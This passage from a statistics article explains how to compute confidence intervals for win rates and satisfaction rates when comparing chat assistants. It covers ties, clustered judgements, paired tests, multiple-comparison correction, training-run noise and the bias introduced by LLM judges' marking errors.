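Even the assistant trained with SFTUSER, then, satisfied fewer checklist items than the untrained original in roughly a quarter of the conversations.

The implied tie shares are plausible, since they are close to the 18% calculated earlier for two equally good assistants that each satisfy about half of a ten-item checklist. RPUSER1 and Initial may tie more often than the other pairs because training against RPUSER1 changed the satisfaction rate least, by 2.5 points.

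The ranges are wide because the published half-widths are rounded, and a change of 0.1 points in the half-width moves the tie share by about 6 points. A second decimal place would have narrowed each range to less than one point. The result also depends on $n$. If the judges had failed to mark 24 conversations and the true number were 1,000, the first tie share would rise by nearly 2 points. The formula applies only to intervals calculated this way, not to those Suh and colleagues give for their user study, which come from resampling whole conversations.

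### Intervals with no width, and intervals above 100%

Suppose A wins all 20 conversations in a test. The mean score and every squared score are 1, so the variance is zero and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. This interval is too narrow, because an assistant with a true win rate of 86% would still win all 20 conversations about 5% of the time.

Ties can also give the interval zero width. If all 20 conversations tie, the variance is again zero and the interval is 50% to 50%. But if the true tie rate were 86%, 20 ties in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. A's true win rate could then be as high as 57%, if it won all the remaining 14%, or as low as 43%, if it lost them all.

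The interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, gives an example that corresponds to 98 wins and 2 ties in 100 conversations. The win rate is 99%, and the Wald interval runs from 97.6% to 100.4%. An evaluator can cut the interval off at 100%, but the overshoot is a sign that the normal curve describes the uncertainty poorly.

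These cases are easy to spot, unlike the more troublesome intervals that look reasonable but contain the true rate less often than they should.

### How often the interval contains the true rate

The *coverage* of an interval is the share of samples in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Statisticians can calculate its actual coverage by fixing a true rate, listing every possible sample and adding up the probabilities of the samples whose intervals contain that rate.

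*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for two outcomes, as in a win rate without ties. When the true rate is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40, so more data can make the interval less reliable.

This happens because wins come in whole numbers. With 17 conversations, any result from 5 to 12 wins gives an interval that contains 50%. With 18 conversations, the interval for 5 wins ends at 48.5%, so only results from 6 to 12 wins give one that does. The extra conversation excludes a fairly common result, and coverage drops by almost five percentage points.

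Brown and colleagues found the same jumps with the sample size fixed. With 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% for a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% for one of 10.7%. With the true rate fixed at 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then falls to 79.2% at 592. By symmetry, the same holds for a rate of 99.5%, which a strong assistant might reach against a very weak baseline.

Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 observations and a true rate of 50%, both numbers are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues also proved that, however large the sample, coverage is at most about 87.5% for some true rates that satisfy a threshold of 5, and at most about 92.6% for some that satisfy a threshold of 10.

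Raising the confidence level doesn't help either. They calculated that a nominal 99% interval from 20 observations covers the true rate 88.3% of the time, averaged across all possible true rates.

Language model evaluations with few questions run into the same problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, generated 200 data sets for each rate and size, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals missed it 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and they did worse with fewer questions.

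This average includes true rates close to 0 and 100%, where the Wald interval performs worst. For a true rate of 50% and 100 conversations without ties, its exact coverage is 94.3%, close to the nominal 95%. Two assistants of similar quality will usually have a win rate near 50%.

Ties probably reduce the jumps that Brown and colleagues describe, because half points give the win rate about twice as many possible values. But when most conversations tie, coverage can be far worse than in any of these examples. Newcombe calculated coverage for 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample sizes between 10 and 100. The Wald interval with ties had an average coverage of 85.4%, and in the worst case it contained the true rate in fewer than one sample in a thousand. In cases like that, nearly every sample consists entirely of ties, so the interval shrinks to the single point 50% and misses a true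 rate slightly above or below it.

Newcombe chose his combinations to resemble medical comparisons, and in half of them more than 80% of the pairs tied. The WildBench results imply tie shares below 25%, so his average is too pessimistic for that kind of comparison. His average is more relevant when two versions of an assistant rarely differ, or when the judge calls a tie whenever possible.

Bowyer and colleagues put "a few hundred" in their title, but they decline to name a minimum number of conversations for the Wald interval because it would depend on the rate and the type of data. They accept the interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but warn that reporting results by category splits a large benchmark into small ones. For example, a win rate for role-playing requests alone uses far fewer than WildBench's 1,024 conversations.

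### Wilson's interval and the problem of ties

Bowyer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both recommend the Wilson interval for small samples with two outcomes. The Wald method calculates one standard error from the observed rate and uses it throughout. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true rate $p_0$, calculates the standard error that $p_0$ would imply, and keeps $p_0$ if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

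$$\left|\hat p - p_0\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

After 20 wins in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. If the true rate were 83.9%, the standard error would be 8.2 points, and the observed 100% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. The interval has a sensible width because the Wilson method computes the standard error from the assumed true rate rather than from the observed rate, which would give a variance of zero.

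Wilson's formula is built for two outcomes, and some current software has the same limitation. Chandrahas's (2026) *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers the Wilson interval only for scores of 0 and 1 and provides bootstrap intervals for other scores.

Suppose A wins 18 of 30 conversations, ties 6 and loses 6, for a half-credit rate of 70%. An evaluator could try to apply Wilson's formula in three ways.

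Dropping the ties leaves 18 wins in 24, or 75%, with an interval from 55.1% to 88.0%. This interval is sound for the rate without ties, but it does not account for uncertainty in the share of ties.

The evaluator could convert those limits back to the half-credit scale by assuming that exactly 20% of conversations tie, which gives 54.1% to 80.4%. But the 20% is an estimate from 30 conversations. Newcombe tested two methods that make the same assumption but use other good intervals for a single proportion. Their average coverage was only 76% and 78% in his tie-heavy cases.

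The remaining option is to enter the half-credit rate directly, as if A had won 21 of 30 comparisons. This gives an interval of 52.1% to 83.3%, which is too wide because it uses the binomial variance. If all of 20 comparisons were ties, the interval would run from 30% to 70%.

### The bootstrap

A *percentile bootstrap* needs no variance formula. The evaluator draws $n$ conversations at random from the sample, with replacement, and calculates their win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Ties need no special treatment because each resampled conversation keeps its score.

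*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) reports half-credit win rates this way, with 5,000 resamples of the test prompts. It uses 90% intervals, which are about 16% narrower than 95% intervals from the same data, so readers should check the confidence level before comparing papers.

The bootstrap doesn't solve the small-sample problem, though it is popular partly because it seems to avoid assumptions. If an assistant wins all 20 comparisons, every resample also consists of 20 wins, so the interval still has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, bootstrap intervals, like Wald intervals, contained the true value too rarely. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the standard error formula gives the same answer with less computing.

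Suh and colleagues found that the bootstrap and Wald intervals agreed in the settings they report. This agreement supports their use of the normal approximation for about 1,000 conversations and win rates well away from 0 and 100%. It would be much weaker support with 20 conversations, because the two methods fail in similar ways at that sample size.

### Bayesian intervals

To compute a Bayesian interval, we start with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before we see any data, and update it with the results. The updated distribution is the *posterior*, and a 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of its probability.

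For three outcomes, the convenient prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one. The uniform version treats every combination of win, tie and loss shares as equally likely. Updating it only requires adding one to each count:

$$(p_W, p_T, p_L) \mid \text{data} \sim \operatorname{Dirichlet}(W+1,\; T+1,\; L+1).$$

To get the interval, the evaluator draws several thousand sets of shares from this distribution, calculates $p_W + \tfrac12 p_T$ for each and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Bowyer and colleagues give a few lines of code that do this for the four types of hits and misses behind the F1 score, an accuracy measure, and the code needs little change to handle wins, ties and losses.

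For the sample of 18 wins, 6 ties and 6 losses, the interval runs from about 54% to 81%. Its centre is a little below the observed 70% because the prior acts like three extra conversations: one win, one tie and one loss. For a sample of 20 ties in 20 conversations, the interval runs from 43.6% to 56.4%.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the method to any number of categories and any set of weights, with formulas for the posterior mean and standard deviation, so it would also suit judges that choose among five verdicts. The method also allows a prior based on earlier results, but an evaluator who expects the new assistant to win should use one cautiously, because the prior can strongly influence the result when the sample is small.

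The same draws give the probability that A is better than B, which a confidence interval can't provide. This probability is the share of draws in which $p_W$ exceeds $p_L$. It depends on the prior, though less as the sample grows.

### Borrowing from medical statistics

Medical researchers often apply two diagnostic tests to the same patients to see which detects more cases. Some patients test positive only on the new test, some only on the old one, and the rest get the same result on both. These groups correspond to wins, losses and ties. The difference between the two detection rates is $(W-L)/n$, the net margin.

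The half-credit win rate is a linear function of that difference, so we can convert any interval for the difference into an interval for the win rate by adding 1 to each limit and dividing by 2. For example, a difference between −10 and 20 percentage points corresponds to a win rate between 45% and 60%. Converting the standard Wald interval for paired tests this way gives exactly the interval that Suh and colleagues derive, so decades of research on the Wald interval's weaknesses and possible replacements also apply to theirs.

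The simplest replacements add a few imaginary observations and then use the Wald formula. Agresti and Min (2005) add half an observation to each cell of the table that cross-classifies the two tests, which in a chat comparison adds half a win, half a loss and one tie. Bonett and Price add one win and one loss. Both methods increase $n$ by 2, pull the estimate slightly towards 50% and keep the variance above zero. With 18 wins, 6 ties and 6 losses, the Agresti–Min counts are 18.5, 7 and 6.5 out of 32, giving an adjusted win rate of 68.75% and an interval of 54.9% to 82.6%.

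Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, applies Wilson's idea to paired data. For each possible net margin $\delta$, the method finds the shares of wins, ties and losses that fit the data best while having that margin, and uses the standard error they imply. The limits are the two values of $\delta$ that satisfy

$$\frac{W - L - n\delta}{\sqrt{n\left[\,2q + \delta(1-\delta)\right]}} = \pm 1.96,$$

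where $q$ is the best-fitting share of losses,

$$q = \frac{\sqrt{b^2 - 4ac} - b}{2a},$$

with $a = 2n$, $b = (2n - W + L)\,\delta - W - L$ and $c = -L\,\delta(1-\delta)$.

A computer finds the two solutions by trial and error. In the sample of 30 they are 0.083 and 0.638, so the interval for the win rate runs from 54.1% to 81.9%. The formula uses only the numbers of wins, losses and conversations. When there are no ties, it reduces to Wilson's interval, so it is the natural way to adapt Wilson's method to ties. When every conversation ties, the limits for the net margin are $\pm z^2/(n+z^2)$ with $z = 1.96$. After 20 ties, this gives an interval for the win rate from 41.9% to 58.1%.

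Newcombe proposes another method, which calculates a Wilson interval for each test's detection rate and combines the two intervals, allowing for correlation between the tests' results. It also requires knowing how many of the ties are cases that both tests detected and how many are cases that both missed. Ties in chat comparisons often can't be split this way, because two replies that each satisfy seven of eleven checklist items have tied without either simply succeeding or failing.

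How the ties divide between joint successes and joint failures often matters little. In the sample of 30, Newcombe's method gives 54.4% to 81.6% if the six ties split evenly and 54.3% to 81.7% if all six were joint successes. The split matters more when every conversation ties. After 20 ties, the interval is 45.5% to 54.5% with an even split but 41.9% to 58.1% if all the ties are of one kind. Newcombe also describes methods that ignore the split, but they need more computation.

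Here are the 95% intervals for the three small samples, cut off at 100% where necessary. Newcombe's row assumes an even split of the ties.

| Method | 18 wins, 6 ties, 6 losses | 20 wins | 20 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55.7–84.3% | 100–100% | 50–50% |
| Percentile bootstrap | about 55–83% | 100–100% | 50–50% |
| Wilson, ties entered as half wins | 52.1–83.3% | 83.9–100% | 29.9–70.1% |
| Agresti–Min | 54.9–82.6% | 88.0–100% | 45.5–54.5% |
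| Bonett–Price | 54.5–83.0% | 86.8–100% | 43.7–56.3% |
| Newcombe | 54.4–81.6% | 88.6–100% | 45.5–54.5% |
| Tango | 54.1–81.9% | 83.9–100% | 41.9–58.1% |
| Dirichlet, uniform prior | about 54–81% | 82–99% | 43.6–56.4% |

In the first sample, all the methods lead to the conclusion that A is probably better, by an uncertain amount. The Wald limits are one to three points higher than those from the methods designed for small samples, which pull their limits towards 50%. The methods differ much more on the two samples without any variation.

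### Choosing among them

In Newcombe's tests, the method in the table averaged 96.7% coverage, and its coverage never fell below 90.3%. The Wald interval averaged 85.4%. The tests didn't include the intervals of Tango, Agresti and Min, or Bonett and Price.

Tango ran simulations of a closely related significance test. One setting corresponds to an assistant that never wins, loses 10% of conversations and ties the rest. Its true deficit is exactly 10 points, so a test at the 5% level should wrongly conclude that the deficit is smaller than 10 points in about 5% of samples. With 30 observations, a test based on the Wald standard error did so in 18.7% of samples and Tango's test in 4.4%. In a setting with 20% wins and 30% losses, the rates were 5.7% and 4.8%. The Wald method performs worst when one of the assistants almost never wins, and reasonably well when wins and losses are both common.

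The most recent comparison is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which tested many intervals on simulated and real evaluation data. For two models with a yes-or-no score on each question, it recommends Bonett–Price, whose coverage never fell below 90%. It rejects another method that gave tighter intervals on average, because that method's coverage dropped to 80% in the worst case. Yes-or-no scores for two models produce the same three outcomes as a paired medical test (win, loss or tie), so the recommendation should carry over to win rates.

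Bonett–Price is a good default for a small comparison, because an evaluator can calculate it by adding two numbers and reusing the Wald formula. Tango's interval, which existing software can calculate, is preferable when nearly all the conversations have the same outcome, because it can't go past 100%. *Paired contrasts*, the documentation of a package for the statistical language R, recommends a version of Tango's interval with a correction for skewness, which makes it miss the true value equally often on either side.

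The choice of interval hardly matters with larger samples. For 480 wins, 160 ties and 360 losses, the Agresti–Min limits differ from the Wald limits by less than 0.02 percentage points. At that size, possible dependence between the 1,000 conversations is a bigger concern, because every interval in the table assumes they are independent.

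## Comparisons that are not independent

The Wald interval assumes that the result of one comparison does not help predict the result of another. This is reasonable for WildBench, where each assistant writes one reply per conversation and each conversation came from a different device. It is doubtful for the user study by Suh and colleagues, where every participant made at least five choices.

### Several choices by one person

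Someone who likes short replies will tend to pick the more concise assistant at every turn. A participant's choices also share a topic. Because the conversation continues from the chosen reply, each choice affects the next pair of replies. Five choices by one person therefore usually give less information than one choice by each of five people.

Miller handles this with a *clustered standard error*. Let $X_{ci}$ be the score of choice $i$ in conversation $c$, let $n$ be the total number of choices, and let $\operatorname{SE}_0$ be the ordinary standard error of the win rate $\hat p$. Then

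$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\operatorname{SE}_0^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(X_{ci}-\hat p)(X_{cj}-\hat p)}.$$

The extra term multiplies the deviations of every two choices in the same conversation. It is positive if choices in a conversation tend to agree. The formula is easier to read in an equivalent form, which adds up each conversation's deviations before squaring them:

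$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (X_{ci}-\hat p)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose the win rate is 58% and a participant chooses the winning assistant five times out of five. The deviations add up to 5 × 0.42 = 2.1, so this conversation contributes 2.1² = 4.41 to the outer sum. The ordinary formula, which squares each deviation separately, would give 0.88. A participant who splits three to two contributes 0.01, compared with 1.20 under the ordinary formula. Consistent participants therefore widen the interval, while evenly split ones narrow it.

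If every conversation has $m$ choices and any two choices in a conversation have a correlation of $r$, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)r.$$

With five choices per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between choices in the same conversation, the design effect is 1.8, so 450 choices give as much information as 450/1.8 = 250 independent ones. For a win rate of 58% without ties, this increases the half-width of the 95% interval from 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

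Adding participants increases the effective sample size more than adding turns does. At the same correlation, doubling the number of turns from five to ten raises it from 250 to about 320, whereas doubling the number of participants raises it to 500.

The correlation varies a lot between data sets. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks with grouped questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one.

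Human judgements can cluster strongly too. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people tried to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. Each condition had 600 judgements, six on each of 100 messages. Independent judgements would give a confidence interval half-width of about 4.0 points, but the reported half-widths run from 4.5 to 6.1. These imply design effects of roughly 1.3 to 2.3, so the 600 judgements carried about as much information as 260 to 460 independent ones. The judgements also cluster by participant, since each of the 360 participants made about ten.

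Suh and colleagues use a *conversation-level bootstrap*, which needs no estimate of the correlation. It works like the percentile bootstrap for single comparisons, except that the evaluator resamples whole conversations. For a pair of assistants with 90 participants, each new sample has 90 conversations, each with all its turns.

If a participant chose the same assistant five times, all five choices enter or leave the sample together. Resampling single choices would separate them and make the interval as narrow as if 450 different people had each made one choice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because most of the test questions appear in six paraphrases. Chandrahas's software library also includes a bootstrap over whole clusters.

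In the user study, the bootstrap half-width for SFTUser against the untrained assistant is 3.8 points, surprisingly narrower than the 4.6 points expected from 450 independent choices without ties. Ties and extra turns both narrow the interval, but even with independent choices, reaching 3.8 points would take about 31% ties or about 665 choices. The choices within a conversation were probably only weakly correlated, so a correlation of 0.2 looks too high for this study, though the evaluators could not have known that before collecting the data.

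An older alternative is to reduce each conversation to a single result. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, used nearly the same design as Suh and colleagues, with six turns and a conversation that continued from the chosen reply. In one analysis, they counted the model chosen on more turns as the winner of the conversation. This removes the dependence between turns but changes what the win rate measures. A chatbot fine-tuned on dialogue won 82% of turns against its untuned version but 93% of conversations, because a narrow majority of turns counts as a full win.

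Counting whole conversations also leaves far fewer observations, so Smith and colleagues went back to single turns and used a binomial test when they estimated how much paid time each method needs to reach significance. That test assumes independent choices, so the estimates are too low if people chose consistently. Averaging the scores within each conversation and treating each average as one observation would have avoided both problems.

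None of these methods corrects for the effect of continuing from the chosen reply. After a participant picks A's first draft, B has to revise A's draft instead of its own. If this helps the weaker assistant, later turns will understate the difference between the two. Clustering would not correct the win rate because it only changes the width of the interval.

### Two assistants on the same conversations

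Dependence can also make a comparison more precise, because subtracting one satisfaction rate from the other within each conversation removes much of the variation in difficulty. If $d_i$ is the difference in conversation $i$ and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences, the *paired standard error* over $N$ conversations is

$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt N} = \sqrt{\operatorname{SE}_A^2 + \operatorname{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\operatorname{SE}_A\operatorname{SE}_B},$$

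where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two assistants' rates across conversations. If a benchmark has several conversations from each user, the evaluator can put the differences $d_i$ into the clustered formula.

The untrained assistant had a satisfaction rate of 51.1% and RPUser1 had one of 53.6%, each with a standard error of 1.0 points. This 2.5-point gap is significant at the 5% level under some methods but not others.

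| Method | Gap needed | Is 2.5 points enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Require that the two 95% intervals don't overlap | 3.9 points | No |
| Standard error of the difference, ignoring pairing | 2.8 points | No |
| Paired standard error, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 points | Yes |
| Paired standard error, correlation 0.8 | 1.2 points | Yes |

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap amounts to adding their standard errors, as if both estimates were likely to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. If the two assistants' scores have a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator who relies on overlap needs four times as many conversations to detect the same gap as one who uses a paired test.

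Suh and colleagues don't report the correlation, but 0.5 is a plausible guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs on tests with right and wrong answers. On many of these tests, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Wang cautions that this may not hold for other types of evaluation.

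At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance if the two assistants' rates are equally variable. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, since the paper's formula gives one half.

A win rate is already paired, because each score compares two replies to the same request. RPUser1's win rate against the untrained assistant was 55.4% ± 2.7 points, which is almost four standard errors above 50%. The win rate therefore shows a clear difference, even though the satisfaction rates computed from the same item marks have overlapping intervals.

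### Ten comparisons among five assistants

Five assistants form ten pairs. When two assistants are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If all five were equally good, ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The ten comparisons on WildBench aren't independent, because each assistant's replies are used in four of them. If the untrained assistant happened to write unusually poor replies, the other four would all do better against it. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of at least one to about 29%, still a high rate.

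*Holm's correction* keeps that chance at or below 5%, no matter how the comparisons depend on one another. It uses each comparison's *p-value*, which is the probability of a win rate at least as far from 50% as the one observed if the two assistants were equally good.

1. Sort the ten p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, up to 0.05/1 for the largest.
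3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the comparisons before it are significant.

The correction doesn't change the main results of Suh and colleagues. Nine of the ten win rates are more than 3.6 standard errors from 50%, with p-values below 0.001, and remain significant after the correction. RPUser3's 51.0% win rate against RPUser2 isn't significant with or without it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters more for Suh and colleagues' experiment on simulator size. They also ran the RPUser3 role-play on two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and report that larger role-playing simulators brought no statistically significant gain. But the assistant trained with the 32B simulator beat the one trained with the 14B simulator 53.3% of the time, ± 2.7 points, an interval that excludes 50%. The p-value is about 0.017. Seven of the ten comparisons in this experiment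 have smaller p-values, so Holm's threshold for this one is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The published figures are rounded, so the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.013 to 0.021. The gain is significant without a correction, but these figures can't show whether it remains significant with one.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after the correction three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) weren't significant. By the usual formula, all three would have been significant without the correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

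The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluators made, including those they left out of the paper. Evaluators who care about only a few pairs can name them in advance and correct for just those.

Win rates also need not be transitive. Assistant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Chance can also create such a cycle if some of the win rates are close to 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a side-by-side preference as a win only if it exceeded 52.5%, though they found the same patterns without the threshold. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six prompt templates that Xu and colleagues tried brought only limited improvement in judges' consistency.

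The main matrix from Suh and colleagues contains no circle of assistants in which each beats the next, and the sizes of its win rates are also consistent. Multiplying the odds from the four matches between neighbours, from the untrained assistant up to SFTUser, gives a predicted win rate of 69.2% for SFTUser against the untrained assistant. The actual rate was 68.4% ± 2.6 points, so a single ranking describes these five assistants well.

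### New replies from the same assistant

Suh and colleagues sampled the assistants' replies at random, so a second run on the same 1,024 conversations would have produced different replies and slightly different rates. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from testing on one set of questions instead of another. If $A(x,\varepsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ with random seed $\varepsilon$, then

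$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

With one reply per conversation, the usual standard error covers both the differences between conversations and the randomness of the replies. Lucky and unlucky replies add to the spread of results across conversations, and the standard error is calculated from that spread. The intervals Suh and colleagues give for WildBench therefore need no further allowance for random replies.

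Averaging several replies to each conversation reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two replies per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Evaluators must average the replies within each question first, since treating them as separate observations would bring back the clustering problem. Miller advises against making the model less random to reduce prediction noise. In one example, always taking the model's most likely answer removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise.

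Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) report a different type of uncertainty in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Their ± figures are standard deviations over three sampling runs of each model. They built simulators that privately rate each of the assistant's replies before writing the user's next message, and tested whether these ratings could replace a separate judge during training. The assistant was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its replies following the WildBench checklist procedure of Suh and colleagues.

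| Simulator | Source of reward | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | None | 28.78% ± 0.17 |
| Role-playing model | Separate judge | 39.79% ± 0.70 |
| Role-playing model | Simulator's ratings | 40.52% ± 0.24 |
| Trained on real users' messages | Separate judge | 40.59% ± 0.19 |
| Same, with private ratings | Separate judge | 41.08% ± 0.97 |
| Same, with private ratings | Simulator's ratings | 41.44% ± 0.63 |

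The last row has the highest rate, and using the simulator's ratings cut training computation by more than half. The ± figures measure the spread across three runs that used the same 1,024 conversations, so they don't include the noise from sampling conversations. The standard error of about 1.0 points that Suh and colleagues report for similar rates includes that noise.

Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. An estimate of 0.17 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.09 to 1.07. The estimates in the table, which range from 0.17 to 0.97, may therefore differ only by chance. Pooling all six gives about 0.57.

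Wang describes a much more precise estimate from the same data. The evaluator calculates the variance of the score between runs within each conversation, averages these variances and divides by the number of conversations. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the runs' overall scores had about 500 times the variance of this one.

We can roughly guess the complete standard error. If the total noise is similar to that in the study by Suh and colleagues, Wang's rule of thumb gives a paired standard error of about 1.0 points with one set of replies and perhaps 0.75 with three. The difference of 0.36 points between the last two rows would then be well within the noise, and the difference of 1.65 points between the last row and the role-playing model with a separate judge would be borderline significant.

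The largest component of the noise depends on whether we are measuring the difference between two models or the score of one. For differences between two models, Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise, because pairing removes much of the variation in question difficulty but none of the randomness in the replies. For single models on MT-Bench's open-ended questions, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between questions were the largest component per observation, and that stronger models varied less from one reply to the next.

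Kaplan checks for prediction noise with a *null test*, which compares two independent samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any observed difference is noise. An evaluator of chat assistants could compare an assistant with itself, using separately generated replies for each side, and check that the win rate is close to 50%.

### New training runs

Training is random too. With another seed, the assistant would have been trained on different simulated conversations and ended up slightly different. Wang notes that a training seed affects every question at once, unlike the random choices behind a single reply, so its effect doesn't average out over a large test set. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, significant differences were more common than expected by chance on the nq benchmark and less common on hellaswag.

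Suppose an assistant's satisfaction rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the standard error over conversations is also 1 point. A 95% interval based only on conversations would contain the average rate across training runs about 83% of the time. With four times as many conversations, the interval would be half as wide and contain that average only 62% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of other choices that stay fixed during an evaluation, such as the wording of a prompt.

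Here is what the published ± figures cover.

| Figure | Meaning of ± | New conversations | New replies | New training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, WildBench win rates | 95% half-width | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suh and colleagues, WildBench satisfaction rates | Standard error | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suh and colleagues, user study | 95% half-width | Yes, with new participants | Yes | No |
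| Naous and colleagues, satisfaction rates | Standard deviation of three runs | No | Yes | No |

Suh and colleagues list 16 training runs, one for each combination of eight simulators and two starting models. Their intervals show whether one particular trained assistant is better than another. But they want to know which simulator trains better assistants, and for that question they have only one observation per simulator for each starting model.

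The direct remedy is to train several assistants with each simulator and treat each training run as one observation. A run takes about 600 GPU hours, so five runs for each of the four main simulators would take 12,000, a little more than the 11,000 that Suh and colleagues used for all their training. A smaller check is to repeat one run with a new seed and compare the two assistants, which extends Kaplan's null test to training.

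The existing runs still provide some evidence about whether the type of simulator matters. Starting from the 3B model, Suh and colleagues trained three assistants with simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages and five with role-playing simulators. The first three satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of checklist items, and the other five between 53.6% and 59.2%. If the type of simulator made no difference, the first three would have a 1 in 56 chance of taking the top three places. Leaving out RPUser1, the only simulator that invents its own opening message, raises that chance to 1 in 35.

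The evidence that larger fine-tuned simulators train better assistants is weaker. The three rates rise with simulator size, but they would fall in that order by chance one time in six even if size had no effect.

Naous and colleagues also found that a simulator trained on real messages did better than a role-playing one when a separate judge supplied the reward, but only by 0.8 points. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, SFTUser against RPUser2, the gap is 4.9 points. The two studies used different assistants, simulators and judges, and without repeated training runs we cannot tell how much of the difference between the two gaps is due to chance.

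## Errors made by the judge

The standard errors in the last section don't account for the judge's mistakes. Collecting more conversations averages out only the random ones. If a judge tends to give credit to replies that merely mention a topic, it will keep doing so in the added conversations, and the confidence interval will narrow around the wrong rate.

### How wrong marks distort a satisfaction rate

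A judge can fail a checklist item that the reply satisfies, or pass one that it doesn't. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge correctly marks a satisfied item (its *sensitivity*) and $q_0$ the probability that it correctly marks an unsatisfied one (its *specificity*). If the true satisfaction rate is $\theta$, the expected reported rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose a judge correctly marks 90% of satisfied items and 80% of unsatisfied ones, and two assistants have true rates of 60% and 50%.

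| Share of all items | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and marked satisfied | 54% | 45% |
| Unsatisfied but marked satisfied | 8% | 10% |
| Reported satisfaction rate | 62% | 55% |

The formula can also be written as $p = (q_0+q_1-1)\theta + (1-q_0)$, so the judge's errors multiply every gap by $q_0+q_1-1$. That factor is 0.7 here, which makes the 10-point gap look like 7 points. This judge overrates any assistant with a true rate below 67% and underrates any assistant above it.

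If B's reported rate of 55% has a standard error of 1.0 points, its 95% interval runs from 53.0% to 57.0%. With a hundred times as many conversations, the interval would run from 54.8% to 55.2%. Neither interval contains the true rate of 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated 1,000 verdicts from a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly cancel.

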